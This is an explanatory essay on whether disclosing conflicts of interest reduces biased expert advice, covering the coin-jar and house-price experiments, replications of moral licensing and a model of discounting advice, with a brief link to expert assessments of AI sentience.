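# Conflict-of-interest disclosure as a remedy for biased expert judgment, and what its record implies for assessments of AI sentience

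## Conflicts of interest and what disclosure is meant to do

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a professional duty to judge impartially and also an interest that a particular judgment would serve. A mechanic who decides whether a car needs repairs also earns money by repairing it. A doctor who orders a scan may own part of the clinic that performs it. Disclosure means telling people who rely on an expert's judgment about the expert's conflict of interest. Regulators, medical associations and journals have made disclosure the standard response. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and economists have run experiments to test whether it works. They have found that disclosure sometimes improves people's decisions, often changes nothing, and in some settings leaves people worse off than no disclosure would.

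The expert who gives a judgment or recommendation is the adviser. The client, patient, reader or official who relies on it is the recipient.

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, gives the definition most common in medicine. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence a judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. A doctor who prescribes a company's drugs therefore has a conflict as soon as she buys its shares, even if they never affect a prescription. The conflict is not evidence that she has done anything wrong.

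Advisers still tend to hear "conflict of interest" as an accusation. They answer that money would never sway them, or that people should judge their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies reply that checking either motives or decisions is impractical. Outsiders usually cannot reconstruct the motives behind a long run of small choices, and a serious attempt would greatly invade privacy. Most people who receive the advice cannot judge the decision, and those who can may find the error only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side.

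Conflicts of interest vary in severity. A bigger payment, a longer and closer tie, and more freedom in making the decision all raise the chance of undue influence. The possible harm grows with the number of people who depend on the decision and shrinks when someone independent reviews it.

### Corruption and unintended bias

Some advisers with conflicts of interest lie. For example, a stock analyst whose bank wants a company's business might tell clients to buy its shares even though he thinks they are worthless. But an adviser can also give slanted advice in good faith, through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. People search for and weigh evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want, while feeling impartial.

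In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral dissertation on the side effects of disclosure, Cain argues that unintended bias is a more common problem than deliberate bias. He draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who described how people consult only part of what they know, don't notice that their goals selected that part, and might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion. For example, an auditor whose firm also sells consulting to the company he audits can be biased without ever deciding to mislead anyone. He may look hard at a figure that would embarrass the client, accept a convenient one after a glance, remember the finance director's explanation better than his own first doubt, and sign accounts he believes are fair. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use their account of this process,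 moral seduction theory, to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict has compromised them.

There is experimental evidence that such people are sincere. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied how affiliation with an interested party affects people's public statements and private judgments. The affiliation shifted the private judgments too, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Someone who was merely lying for his side would have had good reason to drop the slant in private, so the researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments. It is harder to say how common honest bias is outside the laboratory, because researchers can't observe motives any better than patients can. Cain's claim that honest bias predominates rests mostly on experiments.

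An honest but biased adviser can disclose her interest but not her bias, because she does not see it, so the recipient has to estimate its size alone. Recipients who think conflicts of interest bias only dishonest people may decide that their adviser is decent and that there is nothing to correct. Advisers encourage this view. In 2000 Gary Shamis, a leading figure in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well-being". The energy company Enron went bankrupt the next year, after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars in reports that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct. Most physicians also believe their objectivity is not for sale, according to an appendix to the 2009 report from the National Academies.

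### Financial and non-financial interests

The interest is often money, but Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) note in *The Limits of Transparency* that it can also be power or status. The National Academies add professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Rules nonetheless concentrate on money. The National Academies think this is reasonable because a committee can measure and compare payments far more objectively than ambition or friendship, not because money corrupts more than other interests.

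Some researchers argue that most non-financial interests are not conflicts of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case in which the judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy worry that if everything counts as a conflict, people will overlook commercial sponsorship, whose effects on research findings are well documented. They offer three rules of thumb for recognizing a conflict. First, a person can in principle eliminate it, as an investigator does by selling shares, whereas nobody can shed her training. Second, it pushes judgment in a consistent direction. Third, its influence can spread far beyond one person, as when an industry funds a whole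 body of research. On this view, personal relationships can create conflicts, since people predictably help their friends, but beliefs and the desire for fame cannot, since a scientist may win fame on either side of a question.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) disagree in *Understanding "interests"*. They hold that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour and are often entangled with financial ones, and they cite others who think prestige may motivate people more than money does.

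Prior public commitment is hard to classify. An expert who has publicly said that a treatment works stands to lose face if it does not. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a qualitative study of the clinical guideline programme at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), includes an older NICE code that listed a clear public statement of opinion as a personal interest if people could reasonably see it as prejudicial to an objective reading of the evidence. Bero and Grundy place published opinions among ordinary interests. Their rule about direction seems to count against this, because although a scientist can seek glory on either side, once she has taken a side in print it is easy to predict which conclusion would help her reputation. Their rule about elimination supports them, because she cannot sell a published opinion as she could sell a share. If a conflict of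 interest requires an interest that a particular judgment would serve, public commitment qualifies, unlike training that favours no particular answer.

Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest in Research Across Scholarly Disciplines*, examined 400 policies from 170 journals, publishers, universities, funders and other scholarly bodies, and found that 92% covered both financial and other interests.

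### Who discloses what to whom

In a clinic, doctors usually disclose their own conflicts of interest to patients. A doctor might tell a patient that she part-owns the clinic to which she is referring him, or that she will receive a fee if he joins a drug trial. He then decides what to do, often on the spot and in front of her. Some countries also have public registers. McCartney (2025), in *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, describes Disclosure UK, where the pharmaceutical industry's trade association has published voluntary declarations by health professionals since 2012. Many other countries, including the United States, have made declarations compulsory through laws known as Sunshine Acts.

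An adviser at a brokerage discloses a conflict by telling a client that she earns a commission on a fund, or that her employer holds shares in the company she recommends. Stock analysts also advise people they never meet, and after the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, the television channels CNBC and CNNfn began requiring them to disclose their conflicts when giving advice on air.

A journal's authors tell the editor about their funding and other ties, and the editor prints this declaration with the article. Peer reviewers also tell the editor about theirs.

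Acting on a disclosure is socially harder for a patient than for a journal reader. The patient hears it from the doctor whose advice he may want to refuse, while the reader sees it in small print and can ignore the article without offending anybody.

### Why disclosure is the usual first remedy

Loewenstein and colleagues write that nearly all policies against the ill effects of conflicts of interest in business, government, the media and academia include disclosure or consist only of it. The 400 scholarly policies fit that description fairly well. Disclosure was covered in 88% of them and management of the conflict in 72%, but only 10% of the policies for researchers addressed enforcement of both disclosure and management.

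Disclosing a conflict is easier than removing it, which can mean rebuilding an institution. Cain suggests that taking the profit motive out of treatment recommendations might require patients to get their diagnosis from one person and their treatment from another. Telling the patient about the conflict takes a sentence. Disclosure also leaves the choice with the recipient. The US senator Philip Hart argued in 1975 that disclosure was a sufficient answer to conflicts in politics, since voters could then decide for themselves whether the conflict had influenced an official. Loewenstein and colleagues are not enthusiastic about disclosure as a remedy, but they still think it desirable in itself because people deserve accurate information.

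Disclosure also lets the conflicted activity continue, which may be valuable. McCartney calls conflicts of interest a "wicked problem" because conflicted people often have knowledge and skills that others need. The National Academies give the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. An early trial may need her involvement to make sure that staff administer the product safely. Disclosing her conflict instead of banning it would let the trial keep her expertise.

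Cain adds less flattering explanations for disclosure's popularity. Drug companies often support disclosure laws, he argues, because they would rather have researchers report financial ties than cut them. Consumer advocates fought for warning labels on cigarettes, and the tobacco industry then cited the labels in court as proof that smokers knew the risks. Accounting firms insisted that disclosure would deal with the conflict between auditing and consulting, and Congress barred firms from selling both to the same client only after a prolonged fight. Regulators benefit too, because disclosure leaves recipients to protect themselves. Disclosure could be popular for all of these reasons, flattering or not, without making anyone's judgment more accurate.

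### What has to happen for disclosure to help

In theory, a recipient who learns of a conflict should discount the advice, either by correcting for possible bias or by giving the advice less weight. Advisers who want people to value their advice should anticipate this and avoid conflicts. In a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the recipient knows the adviser's incentives, and the more closely their interests agree, the more he uses the advice and the better off both are. But as Cain points out, they did not model a recipient who doesn't know those incentives, so we cannot learn from their result what happens when disclosure reveals them.

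Cain sets three conditions for disclosure to work:

1. Recipients can estimate whether, and how far, the conflict has influenced the adviser.
2. They can correct for that influence.
3. The disclosure has no harmful effects of its own, or at least none that recipients leave uncorrected.

It is hard to estimate how much a conflict of interest has influenced an adviser. A recipient would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the incentive and how firmly she holds to professional norms. The disclosure may also be vague. The National Academies note that it might report payments of "over $20,000" when the real sum is $200,000. Correcting for the influence is also hard, because a recipient who knows that a valuation is inflated may still have trouble disregarding it.

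Suppose an adviser's figure exceeds the true value by a bias *b*, and the recipient subtracts *d* before acting on it. The remaining error is *b* − *d*. Disclosure can change both quantities. If the recipient would otherwise subtract too little, disclosure reduces the error only if it raises *d* by more than it raises *b*.

The table gives an example of this with invented numbers, in thousands of dollars. The house's true value is $200,000, and the adviser gains if the recipient overvalues it.

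| Case | Advice | *b* | *d* | Recipient's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 220 | 20 | 5 | 215 | 15 too high |
| Disclosure, same advice | 220 | 20 | 12 | 208 | 8 too high |
| Disclosure, adviser exaggerates | 230 | 30 | 12 | 218 | 18 too high |
| Disclosure, adviser holds back | 212 | 12 | 12 | 200 | none |

The recipient is equally sceptical in all three cases with disclosure, so his outcome depends entirely on the adviser. If she exaggerates, *b* grows by 10 and *d* by only 7, and he ends up worse off than if she had not disclosed her conflict.

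Discounting more can also make the recipient's estimate worse. Suppose the adviser has a conflict but gives the correct figure of 200. A recipient who would have taken off 5 without disclosure now takes off 12, so he ends up 12 below the true value instead of 5. The same can happen with inflated advice if he takes off so much that his estimate is further below the true value than it would otherwise have been above it. For disclosure to help, *d* therefore has to increase by more than *b*, but not by so much that the recipient overcorrects.

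Cain's first two conditions concern *d*. The third concerns *b*, and also *d*, because disclosure might make recipients more trusting or make them feel awkward about refusing. *d* therefore has to measure what recipients do, regardless of what they believe, because a patient who distrusts a recommendation but follows it anyway has subtracted nothing. When the advice is a choice between two options, there is no amount to subtract, so researchers instead count how often recipients follow bad advice.

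Later sections test each term against the evidence, starting with *b*. It grew in an experiment where advisers helped others guess the value of a jar of coins.

The same question arises over AI sentience, the capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad, because the people best placed to judge it often have ties to AI developers. Anyone who relies on their judgments needs to know whether disclosing those ties makes the resulting beliefs more accurate or only makes the process look more honest.

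## How disclosure can make advice more biased

The best-known evidence that disclosure can increase *b*, the bias in the advice itself, comes from an experiment that Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. They paid students to guess how much money was in a jar of coins, and paid other students to advise them. Advisers who earned more from high guesses inflated their advice. When the students guessing were told about this incentive, advisers inflated their advice more than twice as much.

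### The coin-jar experiment

Cain describes the procedure in his dissertation. The participants, 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, came in groups of 6 to 10. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to be an adviser or a recipient for the whole session. Everyone sat in a cubicle and used a code instead of a name, so recipients didn't know whose advice they were reading.

There were six jars. The emptiest held $10.01, the fullest $27.06, and the average was $18.16. Each jar took one round:

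1. The advisers took turns examining the jar closely. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.
2. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form for a recipient. She also gave the experimenters a private estimate of what she thought the jar held, and earned up to $2 if it was accurate.
3. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each recipient, so a recipient could get a different adviser every round.
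4. The recipients saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down their own estimates. They did not know the $10 to $30 range.

A recipient earned $5.00 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, and an estimate off by more than $5 earned nothing. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone their earnings from that round plus a flat $7.50.

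Advisers worked under one of three conditions. With aligned pay, an adviser earned the same amount her recipient earned for the accuracy of his estimate, and this was stated on the form. With an undisclosed conflict, she earned more the further his estimate exceeded the true value, from $1.00 if it was 50 cents too high to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high, and he did not know this. With a disclosed conflict, her pay worked the same way, but he could read in large, bold, underlined type just below her suggestion that her pay depended on how high his estimate was.

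The table gives the averages in dollars. Some answers were missing, so the rows do not always subtract exactly.

| | Aligned pay | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Exaggeration over private estimate | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
| Recipient's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
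| Size of recipient's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Recipient's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and more than doubled the exaggeration. Both differences were statistically significant at the usual .05 level, meaning that if disclosure had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time.

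Cain went back to the data and found that roughly 70% of the advisers with a disclosed conflict exaggerated more than the average adviser with an undisclosed one, so a few advisers were not responsible for the whole increase.

With disclosure, recipients' typical error grew from $5.14 to $6.69 (*p* < .01), and their pay fell from $1.59 to $1.25, a drop that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .052). Advisers earned more, though that difference was not significant either (*p* = .07).

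Disclosure hardly changed the advisers' private estimates. Advisers with a disclosed conflict thought on average that the jar held $16.95 but told recipients $24.16, so they knew that most of the gap was exaggeration. This matters because Cain thinks bias in the professions is mostly unintended. The experiment is good evidence about how disclosure affects advisers who knowingly exaggerate, but much weaker evidence about advisers who believe what they say.

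### What the coin-jar figures do to *b* and *d*

When the conflict was undisclosed, the average suggestion was $2.00 above the average value of the jars (*b*), and recipients discounted it by an average of $3.35 (*d*). When the conflict was disclosed, the average suggestion was $6.00 too high and the average discount was $6.02. So *b* rose by $4.00, but *d* rose by only $2.67.

Although disclosure made the advice more inflated, it brought the average recipient's guess closer to the truth. Students tended to undervalue the jars. Even advisers with aligned pay, who had no reason to distort their answers, privately valued them at $15.62 on average. Recipients whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict therefore guessed $1.35 too low on average, despite the inflated advice. With disclosure, the extra inflation raised the average guess to within two cents of the true value.

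Cain deals with this by using a second benchmark, in which he supposes the jars were worth what the advisers with aligned pay thought. The table shows *b* and *d* on both benchmarks, calculated from his averages.

| Benchmark | Conflict | *b* | *d* | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, $18.16 | Undisclosed | 2.00 | 3.35 | 1.35 too low |
| True value, $18.16 | Disclosed | 6.00 | 6.02 | 0.02 too low |
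| Unconflicted advisers' estimate, $15.62 | Undisclosed | 4.54 | 3.35 | 1.19 too high |
| Unconflicted advisers' estimate, $15.62 | Disclosed | 8.54 | 6.02 | 2.52 too high |

On the second benchmark disclosure roughly doubled the average overestimate. Recipients' pay would have fallen from $1.89 to $1.42, a significant difference.

Recipients' errors could grow on the first benchmark even though their average guess was almost perfect, because high and low guesses cancel in an average. If two hypothetical recipients guess $12 and $24 for an $18 jar, their average is right, but each is off by $6. A recipient's loss depends on the size of his own *b* − *d*, whether he guesses too high or too low. With disclosure, some recipients got greatly inflated advice and some got honest advice, and none could tell which he had. Their estimates were more spread out than without disclosure, as Cain had predicted,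 though the increase in spread was not significant on its own (*p* = .39).

### Weaknesses of the coin-jar experiment

The most serious problem is that the jars were undervalued. As a result, an undisclosed conflict of interest did recipients almost no harm. Their typical error was $5.14 with a conflicted adviser and $5.25 with one whose incentives matched theirs. This makes it hard to test disclosure as a remedy, because there was little harm for it to reduce. The undervaluing also means that a recipient who sensibly discounted a conflicted adviser's figure might move away from the right answer.

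The evidence on discounting is also weak. The average gap between the suggestion and the recipient's estimate, ignoring its direction, rose from $5.17 to $7.64 with disclosure, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = .11). Even that increase may have had little to do with recipients learning how advisers were paid. Recipients had seen the jar for themselves, so they would probably have taken more off a suggestion of $24 than off one of $20 even without the disclosure. Since advisers changed their advice at the same time, the experiment cannot separate recipients' response to the disclosure from their response to the changed advice.

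Cain and his colleagues also dropped two suggestions from one adviser with a disclosed conflict, who had valued one jar at one cent and another at $4,000. Dropping them did not create the result, because the $4,000 suggestion alone would have raised her group's average by about $30.

The setting was artificial too. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and the advisers were anonymous and had no clients to lose. Cain replies that professionals also stand to gain far more from slanted advice than his students did. In the last three rounds, the experimenters announced each jar's true value after everyone had finished with it, so that recipients could learn. Recipients earned less in those rounds than before, $1.35 against $1.64, but the difference was not significant, and Cain warns against reading much into so few rounds.

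### The house-price experiment

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a version of the experiment that used houses instead of jars. The 261 participants came from the Carnegie Mellon community, and recipients estimated the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Cain's dissertation reports the experiment in full.

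Recipients could study a photograph, a map and a description of each house for as long as they liked, rather than for ten seconds. Advisers had the same information plus tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses nearby. Each recipient kept the same adviser for all four houses, so an adviser who gave bad advice on one might lose the recipient's trust on the next. In the last two rounds, both learned what the previous house had sold for.

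The experimenters compared aligned pay with conflicted pay, each with and without disclosure. A recipient earned up to $5.00 for an accurate estimate and nothing if it was off by more than $25,000. A conflicted adviser earned $1.00 if the recipient's estimate was at least $5,000 too high, rising to $5.50 if it was at least $50,000 too high. So that recipients would notice the disclosure, advisers had to copy it by hand beneath their suggestion. It began "As an advisor, I am required to inform you" and then described how they were paid.

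| | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $203,205 | $203,939 | not significant |
| Adviser's suggestion | $236,137 | $255,394 | < .05 |
| Exaggeration over private estimate | $31,351 | $51,562 | < .05 |
| Recipient's discounting | $11,216 | $25,609 | < .05 |
| Recipient's estimate | $221,209 | $229,605 | .23 |
| Recipient's pay per house | $1.37 | $0.87 | < .05 |
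| Adviser's pay per house | $2.67 | $2.98 | .33 |

Advisers whose pay was aligned with the interests of the people they advised suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Disclosure raised the suggestions only when advisers had a conflict of interest.

This experiment avoids the main problem with the jars. Participants tended to overvalue the houses slightly, so inflated advice moved recipients further from the true value and discounting it moved them closer. Recipients earned $1.86 per house when their adviser's pay was aligned with their interests. An undisclosed conflict reduced that to $1.37, and disclosing the conflict reduced it by another 50 cents.

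Recipients discounted the advice by about $14,000 more when they knew about the conflict, a statistically significant increase, but advisers' average suggestion rose by about $19,000. Recipients' estimates were about $31,000 above the average sale price without disclosure and $39,000 above it with disclosure. Neither this change nor the increase in the estimates' spread was statistically significant, but Cain explains that together they cut recipients' earnings by more than a third. This drop in earnings is the clearest evidence of harm, but it depends partly on the pay scale, which rewarded estimates close to the sale price and paid the same for an error of $30,000 as for one of $130,000.

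Neither keeping the same adviser nor learning the earlier sale prices protected recipients. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also report that disclosure led to self-serving advice in another experiment where advisers had reputations.

### Sah's direct replication

In 2019, Sunita Sah, who had worked with Cain and Loewenstein on *The Limits of Transparency*, published a direct replication of the house-price experiment by Cain and colleagues. She had reason to doubt the original result because advisers in some of her own experiments had given less biased advice after disclosing a conflict. She kept the advisers' task the same and made slight changes for recipients.

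Her advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure than without it, as in the original study. She found little or no evidence that disclosure led recipients to make higher or less accurate estimates, or to discount the advice more. But when she pooled her data with the original data, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

Sah says the original experiment also found little or no effect on recipients. Consistent with this, their estimates did not rise significantly, but the dissertation reports significant changes in discounting and pay. Sah's own failure to find an effect on recipients is not strong evidence that there is none. Recipients' estimates in the original experiment varied so much within each group that a study of that size could easily miss an average shift of $8,000.

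The evidence that disclosure increases *b* is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms recipients. The increase appeared in the jar study, in the house study, and again when Sah repeated the house study. The harm shows up mainly in recipients' earnings and in pooled data. All three experiments come from a small circle of researchers who have published together, so a replication by researchers outside that circle would be useful.

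### Strategic exaggeration

Cain and his colleagues give two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects disclosure to make the recipient discount her advice overstates it to compensate.

The pay scale in the coin-jar experiment shows how this could work. A conflicted adviser earned the most when the recipient's estimate was more than $5 too high. Suppose she thinks a jar holds $18, so she wants him to write down at least $23.01. If she expects him to subtract $2 from her suggestion, she should suggest $25.01. If she expects disclosure to make him subtract $5, she should suggest $28.01. The $2 and $5 discounts are invented.

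If she has predicted the discount correctly, the recipient's estimate is $23.01 in both cases, because disclosure has raised *b* and *d* by the same $3. He ends up worse off only if she has overestimated how suspicious disclosure will make him or has exaggerated further to be safe, both of which Cain mentions. Advisers may well overestimate the suspicion, because disclosure seems a stronger warning to them than to their recipients.

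Loewenstein and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection to this explanation. If an adviser can earn more by exaggerating more, she should already have been exaggerating as much as possible before disclosure. Something must have been holding her back, such as her conscience or a fear that the recipient would stop believing her. After disclosure, that fear could also lead a shrewd adviser to tone her advice down, because a recipient who knows about her incentive might ignore a suggestion of $28 completely but accept one of $21.

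Study 1 of the 2011 paper tested for strategic exaggeration. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected recipients to discount anything too obviously inflated. The researchers call this second response strategic restraint. So advisers do think about how recipients will react, but this can lead them to give either more or less biased advice, and the average effect depends on the mix of advisers.

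Cain points out that an adviser might also exaggerate for the recipient's own good. For example, a doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is the best one for her patient but have to tell him that its manufacturer funds her research. If she worries that this will put him off a treatment he needs, she may play up the drug's benefits. If the funding has already biased her belief, disclosure then adds a deliberate exaggeration to an unintended one. This is probably the best reason to think that the effect could extend to honest advisers, but the jar and house experiments did not test it, because their conflicted advisers gained only when recipients got the answer wrong.

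### Moral licensing

The other explanation is moral licensing, in which a person who has done something that seems honest or good then feels freer to act selfishly. On this account, guilt limits how far an adviser will mislead a recipient, and disclosure relieves that guilt.

Strategic exaggeration requires an adviser to believe that disclosure will influence the recipient. Moral licensing can happen without that belief, but only if she cared about the recipient to begin with. A completely unscrupulous adviser has no guilt to relieve, and an adviser who sincerely believes her biased advice has little, because she doesn't think she is misleading anyone.

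Researchers could in principle separate the mechanisms by varying what the adviser knows. If she discloses her conflict but knows that the disclosure will be removed before the recipient sees her advice, she has no strategic reason to exaggerate. If a regulator tells the recipient about the conflict and the adviser knows this, she has a strategic reason to exaggerate but has not made an honest disclosure of her own.

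Study 2 of the 2011 paper tested moral licensing by asking participants for moral judgments. They thought it less unethical to give biased advice with the intention of misleading someone if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. The result is strong evidence that people find disclosure a persuasive excuse for biased advice, but it does not show whether advisers who accept the excuse go on to exaggerate more. Studies 1 and 2 each made one mechanism more plausible, but neither measured how much each mechanism contributed to the extra $4.00 on a jar or the extra $19,000 on a house.

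"Moral licensing" also covers two different ideas in this literature. One is moral credit, where a person feels that a good deed has earned her some leeway. The other is fair warning, where the adviser reasons that a recipient who knows about her conflict should expect bias and can look after himself. The experiments fit fair warning better. With the jars, according to the dissertation, the disclosure was part of the form, so the adviser had done nothing to be proud of (though Loewenstein and colleagues remember those disclosures as handwritten). With the houses, she did write out the disclosure, but only because the experimenters required it. Judging deception less harshly after a disclosure also seems closer to fair warning, since the recipient knew the risks.

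Cain suspects, more cynically, that many people care less about being fair than about not disappointing someone who expects fairness. In experiments he ran with Jason Dana and Robyn Dawes, people gave money to an anonymous stranger, but many took it back when they could do so without the stranger finding out. He compares them to someone who gives to a beggar face to face but would rather cross the street to avoid him. If he is right, disclosure makes advice worse by leading the recipient to expect less fairness, and the adviser's feelings about her own honesty hardly matter.

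### The replication record of moral licensing

The moral credit version has a large literature of its own. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the original demonstration in 2001. People who had first been given a chance to choose a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. They found a similar pattern for sexism. Other researchers later reported that people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products and are more willing to buy luxuries after imagining that they have volunteered.

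In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.31 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A second meta-analysis, by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), covered 106 studies and estimated an effect of 0.32.

The agreement between the two meta-analyses is weaker evidence than it appears, because they drew on many of the same studies and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) rechecked the data and found coding errors, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3 in the 2017 meta-analysis.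 After they corrected these errors and removed overlapping results, the remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27.

Kuper and Bott then tried two ways of correcting for the missing studies. The first uses the fact that small studies give imprecise results, so they usually reach significance only when they happen to find a large effect. If small studies report bigger effects than large ones, that suggests small studies with non-significant results went unpublished. The method fits a line through this pattern to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The estimate was −0.05, effectively zero. The second method estimates how likely journals are to publish a non-significant result and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

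Large new studies don't have this problem, as long as the researchers publish whatever they find. Kuper and Bott cite two sets of them, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found no licensing. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, tested 3,134 participants in a repeat of a study by Monin and Miller. It did find an effect, but at 0.15 it was half the size the meta-analyses had suggested.

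The broadest test so far is also the least encouraging. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) started with 224 articles, identified about 110 experiments that they could run online, and randomly chose some to repeat. They preregistered their methods and used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Don Moore, a co-author of both the coin-jar and house-price papers, was one of the senior researchers.

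The sample produced 25 separate findings. The original studies showed moral licensing in 73% of them, but the replications showed it in only two (8%), one of which was only marginally significant. In another 20%, the replications found the opposite, with people who had done something good going on to behave better. The other 72% showed no effect. Most of the original studies were far too small. If the effects are as large as the replications suggest, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tested.

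One possible explanation, according to Donnelly and colleagues, is that the effects exist but are smaller than people thought. Another is that many of the original findings were false positives. They could test only what works online, and some materials may be dated, since a statement about race from 2011 might not mean the same to participants ten years later. Still, these problems would be very unlikely to remove nearly all of a robust effect.

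Some researchers argue that licensing does happen, but only under certain conditions. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin suggest that people repeat good behaviour when they connect it with their values, and are more likely to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. Others have proposed that good deeds license bad ones only when they take little effort. A compulsory one-line disclosure is concrete and takes little effort, so it should be a good candidate for licensing on either theory. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports that the effect depends on whether someone is watching, which fits Cain's suspicion that people care more about others' expectations than about a private moral balance. But with so few solid effects, it is easy to find a condition that seems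 to explain why some studies found licensing and others didn't. Donnelly and colleagues recommend establishing one reliable demonstration first.

This weakens the case for moral credit as an explanation of what advisers do after disclosure. The early papers on disclosure cite Monin and Miller in support of it, and that support is now much weaker. The case for fair warning is less affected. None of the good deeds in the audit involved telling someone about a conflict of interest, and a person can decide that it is acceptable to exaggerate to a warned recipient without feeling virtuous. Doubts about the explanation also don't change the finding that advisers in Sah's replication exaggerated more after disclosure.

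Knowing why disclosure affects advice helps predict what professionals will do. Cain expects disclosure to do the most damage where professional norms are barely keeping bias in check, because it gives advisers permission to relax them. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can instead reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, because it reminds them of that norm.

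## How well recipients correct for a disclosed conflict

In the house-price experiment, recipients discounted conflicted advice more when they knew about the conflict, but advisers had inflated their advice by even more. A recipient's discount, *d*, can be too small, as it was here, or too large. The right size depends on what he already knew and how much bias he had reason to expect.

### What correct discounting requires

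Suppose a recipient wants to estimate an amount of money and an adviser suggests a figure. Her figure equals the true amount, plus her bias, plus noise, which is the random error that even an honest adviser makes. His best estimate is

*m* + *w*(*r* − *μ* − *m*)

- *m* is his prior mean, the estimate he would have given before hearing her.
- *r* is her report, the figure she suggests.
- *μ* is the bias he expects from her on average. It is positive if he expects her to overstate.
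- *w* is the weight he should put on her report, between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of the quantity divided by the sum of the variances of the quantity, the bias and the noise.

A variance is the square of a standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely something spreads around its average. The quantity's variance reflects how unsure he was of the amount before she spoke, and the bias's variance reflects how unsure he is about her bias. He subtracts the bias he expects from what she said, then moves his own guess a fraction *w* of the way towards the result. The more unsure he was of his own guess, the further he moves, but uncertainty about her bias makes him move less.

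"Best" here means having the smallest average squared error. The formula assumes that the amount, the bias and the noise are unrelated and follow bell curves.

In an invented example, a recipient thinks a jar holds about $15 (SD $5). His adviser suggests $24. Advisers' suggestions are biased upward by $7 and have random noise with an SD of $3. The $24 suggestion and the $7 bias are close to the averages for disclosed conflicts in the coin-jar experiment.

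| What he assumes about her bias | *w* | His estimate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has none | 0.74 | $21.62 | $2.38 |
| It could go either way (average 0, SD $6) | 0.36 | $18.21 | $5.79 |
| She overstates (average $7, SD $6) | 0.36 | $15.71 | $8.29 |

In the bottom row, *w* is 25 ÷ (25 + 36 + 9), or about 0.36. Taking $7 off the suggestion leaves $17, which is $2 above his own guess. Multiplying that $2 by *w* gives about 71 cents.

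If advisers overstate by $7 on average, a recipient who assumes no bias will make estimates that are $5.15 too high on average. Allowing for bias in either direction reduces this error to $2.50, and expecting the $7 overstatement eliminates it. But if he expects a $7 overstatement and the advisers are honest, his estimates will be $2.50 too low.

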